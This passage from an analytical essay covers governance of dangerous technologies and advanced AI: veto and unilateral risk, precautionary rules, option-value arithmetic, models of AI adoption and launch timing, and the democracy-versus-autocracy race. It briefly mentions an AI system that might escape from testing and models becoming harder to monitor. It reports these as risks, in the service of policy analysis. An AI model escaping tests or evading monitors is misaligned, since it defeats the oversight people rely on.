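The distinction is harder to maintain when the information itself is dangerous. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism, which probably only four governments had known. They thought secrecy was keeping nuclear policy in the hands of a small elite. If they were right, the public needed more information to criticise that policy, but publishing the mechanism also risked helping other countries build the bomb.

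Whistleblowers pose a related problem. Most of the officials who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers presumably thought it wrong to do so, and if Ellsberg had deferred to them, the public would not have learned what the papers revealed about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues accept that lone dissenters have often done good, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. But they also suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a wider vote that included outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. A good historical record is also less reassuring when one failure could be irreversible.

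Who gets to vote matters for AI too. If only those able to take a step may vote on it, the vote excludes anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop. A vote among the leading AI companies, for example, would include only people who had already decided to build it.

Giving every critic a veto causes problems too. As the table shows, five cautious judges who can each block a step alone will block 41% of the safe ones. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse and mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council as a possible example.

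### Jonas and the well-informed tyranny

A society might hand dangerous decisions to a few wise and cautious rulers instead of relying on voters. The philosopher Hans Jonas came close to proposing this in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), a book about technology's threat to future generations. Dinneen (2014) explains Jonas's reasoning in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*.

Jonas thought that the power of modern technology had outgrown people's ability to predict its effects. He argued that when the stakes are very high and forecasts are unreliable, we should give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. He based this rule on the moral axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He worried less about nuclear war, which people fear without being taught to, than about a slow catastrophe caused by growing production,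 consumption and population. People do not naturally fear disasters that will happen to their descendants, so he thought they had a duty to imagine such disasters vividly enough to fear them.

Jonas doubted that comfortable people would vote to give up much of their comfort for later generations. He thought a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny" might impose the necessary restraint if matters became desperate. He admired Marxist movements' ability to inspire sacrifice, and considered whether rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good.

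Critics have called this eco-authoritarianism. One of them, Kerry Whiteside, objected that Jonas compared real democracies with an idealised communist state. Dinneen replies that Jonas also discussed real communist states, and that he raised the prospect of tyranny to frighten people into restraint while they still had a choice. This fits Jonas's view that people prophesy doom to prevent it, so it is unfair to mock them when it does not arrive. Even on this charitable reading, Jonas would still be claiming that a tyranny could do better in the emergency.

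His own rule, that bad forecasts deserve priority when the stakes are high, counts against that claim. The rule also applies to the forecast that a tyranny will be poorly informed, or well-intentioned only at first, and that nobody will be able to remove it. A ruler who deceives the public also loses the benefit of their criticism, as Popper's planner does.

### Dahl's reply to the guardians

Dahl (1985) challenged the general case for expert rule in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. He used "guardianship" to mean government by a minority supposedly better qualified than everyone else. He knew that nuclear policy already came close to this. In an earlier essay, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that secrecy had put decisions of great magnitude into a few people's hands.

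Dahl held that guardians would need the moral knowledge to understand what the public good is, the virtue to pursue it, and the technical knowledge to achieve it. Weapons experts may have the technical knowledge, but their training does not provide the other two. For example, physicists might calculate that a test has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, but they cannot work out from physics whether the test is worth that risk, or whether they may impose it on people who have not agreed to it. Dahl objected to citizens giving up the power to take decisions back from experts, not to citizens delegating those decisions, as patients do with surgeons.

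This reply shows that experts have no special right to decide, but not that voters would decide well about a danger nobody has experienced. Voters bring a wider range of interests and suspicions than experts, and they have less reason to want the project to go ahead.

Dahl's objection also applies to a democracy that makes decisions for people outside it. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that no state can govern nuclear weapons democratically on its own, because many of the people its weapons would affect cannot vote there. When France tested its bombs in Polynesia, far from most of its voters, secrecy helped expose thousands of civilians to radioactive contamination, according to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*. Similarly, a democracy that led the world in advanced AI would be a guardian to everyone else, because the rest of humanity would have to trust a government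 that only its own citizens could dismiss.

### Tabarrok on powerful states

Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies to Bostrom. The essay sets aside the obvious harm to freedom and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were true.

He argues from history that states and empires have caused the man-made disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's, and he attributes more than 100 million deaths to the communist governments of China and the Soviet Union. Historians dispute some of these figures, none reaches 15% of humanity, and he says little about the violence that states have prevented. Still, many of the deaths happened inside the states'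 own borders, where a world government would not automatically have prevented them.

Tabarrok then applies instrumental convergence to the world state. The state must stay in power to achieve any purpose, so it has reason to crush dissent, hold back new industries that might produce rivals, and develop dangerous technology for its own use. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to break away, and his panopticon relies on AI systems that watch everyone. Interest groups would also compete to capture the most powerful institution on Earth. Tabarrok points out that governments with ample power to solve problems often make them worse, for instance by subsidising fossil fuels.

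He sometimes writes as though Bostrom had recommended the panopticon, which overstates their disagreement. But he is right that Bostrom shows that a strong authority could prevent certain disasters and says much less about why it would choose to.

Tabarrok's alternative is faster technological progress across many fields. He expects most dangerous inventions to have an antidote, such as a cheap vaccine against an engineered virus, and he wants to shorten the time between the two. Suppose a technology carries a 5% annual risk of catastrophe until its antidote arrives. The chance of surviving a ten-year gap is about 60%, and halving the gap raises it to 77%. This assumes that faster progress does not also raise the annual risk, for example by putting the technology in more hands. It also assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone invents it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people,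 and a virus may need to be released only once. Shortening the gap also doesn't help if the first use of a technology is fatal.

### Nielsen's attempt to keep liberal institutions

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger more seriously than Tabarrok but is just as reluctant to accept a police state. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple and undiscovered methods of causing a catastrophe. To show how a civilisation could be in great danger for a long time without knowing it, he imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary flames. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so once somebody learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, they could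 set the planet alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

Nielsen places his hope in differential technology development, Bostrom's idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. For instance, disease monitoring should come before cheap machines for making DNA. Nielsen wants liberal institutions, including markets, to produce this order by themselves. They do not at present, because companies can charge for only a small part of the benefit when they make everyone safer and bear only a small part of the harm when they endanger everyone. He suggests new ways of funding public goods and perhaps an AI danger tax, modelled on a carbon tax.

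It is hard to know which technologies to slow down, and Tabarrok doubts that governments can predict this or enforce their choices accurately. He argues that if the United States banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium with lasers, companies that wanted it for power stations would obey, but North Korea would not. A tax might go wrong in the same way, but a legislature can adjust a tax more easily than people can overthrow a world government.

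Nielsen does not rule out surveillance. He asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while guaranteeing the liberties people have now. He finds it encouraging that most existing surveillance systems lack outside oversight, effective competition and a division of the work among people with different motives, since this leaves plenty of room for improvement. So far the idea is more a question than a plan, and he concedes that the guarantees could not amount to a mathematical proof.

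### Does central authority only move the mistake?

In the example of the five laboratories, letting one of them decide for all cuts the risk from 41% to 10%, which supports restricting who may take a dangerous step. But letting a majority of independent judges decide would cut it to 0.9%. An authority that silences other people as well as stopping them from acting loses this further reduction. The calculation therefore supports shared decisions more than it supports guardians.

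A lasting authority could also be taken over by people who then make their rule permanent. If, for illustration, a world government had a 0.5% chance of this each year, the chance over a century would be about 39%. Whether the world is safer overall depends on how many dangerous steps the authority prevents in that time, and nobody has good estimates of that number or of the yearly chance of a takeover. Without them, we cannot assume that central control removes the risk of an irreversible mistake, because creating the authority may itself be one. This is why Bengio wanted several laboratories in several democracies.

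Making the authority easy to dissolve would reduce that danger, but if member states can withdraw whenever they like, the authority cannot stop one that is determined to go ahead. If they cannot withdraw, there may be nobody outside the authority with the power to correct it. Narrower powers would help, because an agency that can inspect and halt a few kinds of dangerous work, but cannot censor its critics or command an army, offers much less to anyone who wants to seize it. Even Tabarrok accepts that international monitoring has restrained nuclear weapons. But Bostrom warns that such limited measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

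## Does irreversibility by itself justify caution?

Creating a powerful authority is a drastic form of caution. A milder form is to wait before taking a step that nobody can undo. In the 1970s, economists worked out when the benefits of waiting outweigh the drawbacks, though they were considering decisions about land.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness. A government that preserves the land now can still develop it later, but a government that develops it cannot undo the decision if it then discovers how much people valued the wilderness. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares the expected gains from each use and misses this difference. Arrow and Fisher showed that a government that expects to learn more should count the chance to learn as an extra benefit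 of preservation, even if it has no particular dislike of risk. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

The extra benefit is a form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. Economists call it "quasi-option value", and according to the OECD it requires uncertainty, an irreversible decision, and an opportunity to learn.

An example with invented numbers shows how the three fit together. A new technology yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, in which case using it at all causes a permanent loss of 100. Someone who deploys it now collects both benefits and takes the risk:

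10 + 10 − 0.2 × 100 = 0.

Suppose they wait for one period instead, and in that time find out whether the technology is safe. They give up the first benefit. If the technology is safe they deploy it and collect the second, and if it is unsafe they leave it alone:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

So waiting is better by 8. Now suppose that they can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period at a cost of 15, which includes any harm it has done by then. If they deploy now, they are sure of the first benefit. They get the second if the technology is safe and pay for the withdrawal if it isn't:

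10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 15.

Waiting is still worth 8, so deploying at once is now better. The technology is just as likely to be unsafe as before, but people can correct the mistake before they lose 100. With these numbers, deploying at once is better unless the chance of danger exceeds two in three.

In the irreversible case, waiting helps only because it produces knowledge. If nobody learns anything in the first period, deploying in the second is worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so it is best never to deploy, which is worth 0. Weak knowledge may be no better than none. A test that passes every safe technology and catches 90% of unsafe ones makes waiting worth 6.2. If the test catches only half of the unsafe ones, a policy of deploying after a pass loses 1 on average, so it is still best never to deploy.

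Irreversibility also doesn't settle the matter when people can learn. If the chance of danger were 10%, deploying at once would be worth 10 and waiting to find out would be worth 9. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning for someone who waits, which is 9 here, from the net value of waiting, which is −1. With a loss of 100, waiting is better only if the chance of danger is above one in nine. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 1%.

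Popper's piecemeal reformer would try the technology on a small scale first. Suppose that a trial with a tenth of the users brings a tenth of the benefit, risks a tenth of the permanent harm and shows whether the rest would be safe. It is worth

1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (1 − 10) = 7.2,

which is nearly as good as waiting for a perfect test, and much better than waiting without one. But if one unsafe system could do all the harm however few people used it, the last term becomes 0.2 × (1 − 100) and the trial is worth −10.8.

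### Rules for when nobody knows the odds

The example assumes that people know the chance of danger, and with advanced AI they don't. Some lawyers and philosophers have therefore proposed precautionary rules that need less information.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned option value into a rule for regulators in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. In the example above, a society should be willing to pay up to 8 for this option. Sunstein has a separate rule for catastrophes, based partly on people's failure to appreciate the expected cost of very large losses. Human extinction would fall under both rules.

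The philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked in 2006 when people may go further and use maximin. This rule compares options only by their worst outcomes and picks the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who followed it all the time would never cross a road. Gardiner borrowed three conditions for using it from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
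2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes they could not accept.

He added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Otherwise, as Hopster explains, people would have to take precautions against any catastrophe somebody imagined.

For advanced AI, the first and third conditions plausibly hold. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor partly about whether the danger is realistic. The second condition is the hardest to meet, because a person with an untreatable cancer cares a lot about what AI might add to the present minimum. This condition is easier to meet for a one-year delay than for a permanent ban, so Gardiner's conditions support short delays better than long ones.

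*There is no core to precaution* objects that no single decision rule can capture what careful people do, and offers the varied practices of navigation as a better guide. The objection may be right, but a regulator choosing among several practices still needs a reason to prefer one.

A more serious objection is that every course of action, including doing nothing, closes off some options. Waiting a year may leave a wilderness intact, but some patients who need a new drug will die in that time. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. If humanity might be defenceless against an engineered plague without advanced AI, then both building it and forgoing it could end in extinction, and maximin cannot choose between them. Jonas's rule of giving priority to the bad forecast has the same problem, since both options have bad forecasts. Sunstein himself argued in *Laws of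 Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing because it forbids every option, including inaction.

This defeats any rule that considers the risks of acting and ignores the risks of waiting, but it doesn't show that acting and waiting are equally bad. If people delay a technology for a year, they lose a year of its benefits and some of them die as a result, but the survivors can still deploy it. Choosing well requires comparing the losses, which several economists have tried to do for AI.

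### How fast should a society adopt AI?

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but every year without one makes it less likely that one ever will.

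They found that a society should adopt such a technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage and speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely. In their example, the chance of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. When it arrives, half of the sectors using the technology cannot go back to the old one, and the damage in each sector is between one and five times its output. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster reduce the chance of one from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8%.

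A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, but only when the damage it could do in a sector would exceed what it produces there. One reason is that its capacity for damage also grows faster. The other is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. Where the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

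In the model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

The delays are long partly because the new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one. Switching brings no gain at first, and after ten years the new technology's lead is only about 6% in the slower case. A technology that was already far ahead would justify faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and advise readers to treat its conclusions with caution. The disaster in their model leaves a functioning society behind, so the model describes costly and partly irreversible harm better than it describes extinction.

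They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which more use makes people more likely to discover hidden harm. The table gives his results for how the chance to learn changes the best initial rate of adoption. "Optimists" are planners who expected more good than harm before learning anything.

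| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

The pessimists in the top right corner try a little of the technology because they might learn that it is safe, as with the small trial in the earlier example. Without the chance to learn, they would not adopt it at all.

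Gans thinks laboratories are bad at detecting harms that depend on how people respond. For example, a laboratory cannot show what AI does to schools once students, teachers and examiners have adjusted to it. Both sides could accept his conclusion in Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* that a pause is worth having for what people can learn about the dangers during it. This counts against a general delay of ordinary AI products. The objection is much weaker where the harm might be total, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. Gans's analysis makes good laboratory tests more valuable in those cases. He also recommends funding several different designs for AI, so that people can switch to another if the main one proves harmful.

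### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. Jones (2025) calls a one-time version of this choice "The Oppenheimer Question". In the 2023 model AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Society decides how long to go on. It should stop when

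value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction.

The right-hand side is 10% ÷ 1% = 10. The left-hand side is about 6 in the United States today, where a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and people consume about $40,000 a year. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the left-hand side rises. They should stop when it reaches 10.

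How long people should keep taking the risk depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being (economists call this log utility), they should go on for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling, as it does in many standard economic models, they should stop after four and a half years or less, with a total risk of 4% or lower. If the yearly risk is 2% rather than 1%, they should stop at once in either case. Jones says he made up the two risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

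Nobody learns anything in this model and AI never becomes safer, so option value plays no part in it. The caution comes entirely from the value of what people might lose. Jones also found that poorer people should accept more risk than richer ones, because extra consumption means more to them. The large exception to the cautious results is a case where AI also makes people live much longer. Even those with little use for more money might then accept a large risk of extinction, because the possible gain, like the possible loss, would be years of life.

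### The case against caution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that too much caution made people less safe. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked "trial without error", the demand that people prove anything new harmless before trying it. Nobody can meet this demand, because people discover many of a technology's dangers only by using it. They discover many of its benefits that way too, including benefits to safety, so a society that forbids risky trials gives up protections that those trials would have revealed.

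Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the general ability to cope with whatever happens. Anticipation works well when people know what is coming, but otherwise they spend their resources guarding against the wrong dangers and have less left for the real one. He believed that wealth and knowledge do more for resilience than regulation.

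Wildavsky's argument fits most of the history of technology, and it explains why a rule against every possible harm would itself cause harm. But resilience helps only if society survives the shock. The philosopher Robert Goodin had already argued, in connection with nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only when the errors are likely to be small. Wildavsky's case against caution is therefore strong for recoverable mistakes but much weaker for irreversible ones.

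The physicist David Deutsch, an admirer of Popper, goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. He regards the precautionary principle as blind pessimism, because it assumes that people are safe as they are. Many past civilisations died out because they lacked knowledge that would have saved them, and learning more slowly would not have made them safer. A society that stops creating knowledge to avoid one danger will eventually meet another that it doesn't know how to handle, such as an asteroid or a new disease.

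Deutsch also holds that people must never destroy the means of correcting errors. The two ideas usually agree, since knowledge grows by correcting errors. They conflict when the quickest way to learn something might kill everyone who could use the knowledge, and then the second idea is a reason to hold back. The second idea also rules out a ban that nobody could ever lift. Deutsch's position is therefore compatible with delaying a particular dangerous step, provided that research and criticism continue during the delay.

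A permanent ban would itself be an irreversible mistake if it left humanity far below what it could have achieved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how people might end up with one without ever choosing it. They might postpone the launch each time the date comes, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. This could happen even if everyone's preferences are consistent over time. Those in charge may be healthy enough to prefer a delay of several decades, and by the time it ends, a new generation with the same preference may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but that a single dominant power or an international body might not.

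### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom's main argument is that even a temporary delay would do harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligent machines might cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his view, building them is therefore more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than Russian roulette.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. A launch with probability *x* of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

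(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be one in three.

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, and that people go on dying at the present rate until the launch. The best delay, in years, is

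*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the risk if people launch today, *r* is the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. The table shows what the formula gives for some typical values.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
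| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Delays are short when safety improves very quickly, because the work is soon done. When safety hardly improves, there is no delay, because waiting achieves so little. This agrees with the earlier example, in which waiting without learning was worth nothing. In that example, though, the best response to ignorance was to leave the technology alone. Here it is to launch, because Bostrom counts the present as a slow death sentence.

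Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the optimal delay, and so does an aversion to gambling with one's life. Expecting a much better life after the launch shortens it. He also suggests that safety research would go fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they could then study that system directly. If so, it is often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. In another version, researchers test the system repeatedly, launching early if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, so the option to wait again has value. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that a system worth testing might already be able to escape from the test.

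In both of the cases in the 10% column with a delay, people launch when there is still about a 19% chance of killing everyone. The risk is this high because Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people alive today. On this view extinction is terrible because about eight billion people die, and the loss of all later generations counts for nothing. He notes that if future people count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction, as he argued in 2003. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the best timing all things considered depends on factors he left out, and the paper endorses no policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom nevertheless reads it as a case for rushing, and calls that position abhorrent.

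The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people alive now are not close to death. With the lower rate, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the best delay is still well above 8 months even if only existing people count.

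Even so, delay harms people, and some more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Together with Jones's result about income, this means that no single level of risk is right for everyone. Economists can work out what follows from a given attitude to risk or to future generations, but they can't determine from their expertise which attitude a whole society should adopt, as Dahl said of the physicists.

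### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments have to weigh these arguments when they face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Wildavsky and Deutsch explain why acting too early can do harm, while Sunstein and Gardiner explain why acting too late can do harm.

Waiting to regulate AI differs from waiting in Arrow and Fisher's example, where the wilderness stays as it is while the government waits. While a government waits for more evidence before regulating AI, companies go on building and deploying it. If deployment is the irreversible step, postponing regulation gives up the option that postponing deployment would have kept.

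A government can justify a temporary rule on weaker evidence than a permanent one, as long as somebody uses the time to learn. The technology in the first example causes a permanent loss of 100 if it is unsafe. Delaying it for one period, while researchers find out whether it is safe, forgoes a benefit of 10 if it is safe and avoids a net loss of 80 if it is unsafe (the loss of 100 minus the two benefits of 10). The delay is therefore worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 11%. A rule that nobody can repeal forgoes 20 if the technology is safe, so it is worthwhile only above 20%. If nobody uses the delay to learn, the government will face the same choice when the temporary rule expires, and may well extend it.

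They also need to be able to notice a disaster that has begun. Acemoglu and Lensman treat each quiet year as evidence that the danger is lower, which is reasonable if people would notice a disaster. But AISI found in 2026 that models were becoming harder to monitor. If people would notice only half of the disasters that had begun, 20 quiet years would reduce the chance of danger from 20% to about 15%, instead of 8%. Quiet years with weaker models may be even less informative about a stronger model that nobody has built yet.

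## Should democracies race to lead in AI, or slow down?

If democracies slow down and an autocracy does not, the autocracy may build the most capable AI systems first and use them to make its rule permanent. Racing ahead could also lead to an irreversible mistake, and the steps that avoid one of these outcomes may make the other more likely.

If people lose control of an AI system and can no longer stop it, it hardly matters whether Americans or Chinese built it, and no election can correct the mistake. This risk removes much of the reason for wanting democracies to go first. But the risk of permanent autocracy depends a great deal on who goes first. An autocrat with capable enough AI could lock in his rule at home and perhaps abroad, while an elected government with the same AI would still have to face elections, as long as its constitution held.

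The danger of permanent autocracy thus restores some of the case for democracies to lead in AI, because letting an autocracy lead might be a mistake that nobody can repair. This reason differs from the error-correction argument, in which democracies should lead because they repair their mistakes. It doesn't require a democracy to be wiser or quicker than its rivals, but the democracy must keep control of its AI and still be a democracy afterwards.

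### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has done the most to spread this view. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing.

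In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei feared that powerful AI would free autocrats from relying on people who might refuse an inhumane order. He also feared that a leading country might pull further ahead, because each generation of AI helps to design the next. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, since China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. A balance of power would not remove the danger, because several AI powers could hold one another in check while each permanently repressed its own people.

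Amodei admitted that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposed denying China chips and the machines that make them, to slow it down by a few years so that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully. He called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, from May 2026, made the same argument and relied on the democracies' large lead in computing power.

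In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety, whereas one with a two-year lead could use some of that time to get alignment right. He also wanted much stricter security at American laboratories, because a spy who copied the leading model could wipe out the lead in a day.

A lead helps with safety only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Even if a country is two years ahead of its rival, its best company may be only a few weeks ahead of a domestic competitor and will not feel it has two years to spare. Amodei recognized this problem and wanted laws and industry standards to restrain the race within democracies.

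### What a racing model shows

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals that team's safety level. Every team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

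Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up will therefore hold back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, and this is the most safety that the leader can afford:

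safety of the winner = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1).

With a lead of 0.3 and the highest possible enmity of 1, the winner's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Doubling the lead raises this to 60%, which supports Aschenbrenner's argument. But halving the enmity also raises it to 60%. If export controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, the chance of safety would stay the same.

In this model, the fear of permanent autocracy counts as enmity (*e*). Anyone who thinks a rival's lasting rule would be as bad as extinction has an *e* of 1 and will accept a lot of risk to prevent it. If both sides think this way, each is right to fear that the other will rush.

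Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The teams in their model can't make agreements, however, and rivals who want to agree on limits need to know one another's capabilities. The second result may therefore not count against openness when agreements are possible.

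### The suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety group at MIT, thinks a democratic victory would be worth nothing. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he distinguished an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considered the AI race a suicide race because he expected developers to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He thought that if the West raced, China almost certainly would too, and both would cut corners on safety.

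He proposed that each country pursue "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that do particular jobs, such as finding new medicines or driving cars. Out of self-interest, governments would set safety standards for AI, as they do for drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could quantify its safety. For comparison, he said regulators accept a meltdown risk of less than one in a million per year for a nuclear reactor. Once the United States and China each had such standards, they would have a common interest in pressing other countries to adopt them.

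Tegmark's conclusion follows if loss of control is nearly certain. But if the chance is one in five, someone might reasonably take the risk of racing to avoid something worse. A commenter on his essay identified the crux as whether loss of control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarianism. The commenter guessed that Amodei would put the risk of AI catastrophe at 5–25% and the risk of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acted to prevent it, at 50–75%. Amodei has not endorsed the second figure.

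### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the comparison easier to follow. If democracies race, there is a 20% chance that people lose control of AI, and if they do not, an 80% chance that democracies lead. If democracies are cautious, the figures are 5% and 60%. Let *a* be the chance that an autocratic lead becomes permanent. A good outcome is one in which people keep control and no autocracy is permanent. Its probability is

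(1 − chance of losing control) × (1 − chance that autocracies lead × *a*).

| Chance that an autocratic lead becomes permanent, *a* | Good outcome if democracies race | Good outcome if democracies are cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80% | 95% |
| 50% | 72% | 76% |
| 68% | 69% | 69% |
| 100% | 64% | 57% |

Caution is better if *a* is below about 68%, and racing is better if it is higher. An autocracy that leads for a while and then falls counts as a good outcome here because people could recover from it, though it might be terrible while it lasted.

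People dispute every one of these inputs, and modest changes to them move the break-even point a long way.

| Change to the example | Racing is better if *a* is above |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68% |
| Racing carries a 10% risk of losing control | 25% |
| Racing carries a 30% risk of losing control | Never |
| Cautious democracies lead 50% of the time | 48% |
| Cautious democracies lead 70% of the time | Never |
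| An autocratic leader always runs a 20% risk of losing control | 56% |

The last row covers the case where only democracies are cautious. They can reduce the risk from their own systems to 5%, but they can't make an autocracy careful, and Bengio argued that autocracies would be less careful. The total risk under caution is then 11% rather than 5%, which strengthens the case for racing.

The widest disagreement is over the risk of losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably think both 20% and 5% are far too high. If they are right, there is almost no risk to reduce, and caution would help little. Yudkowsky and Soares would think both figures are far too low, and would say that only stopping helps.

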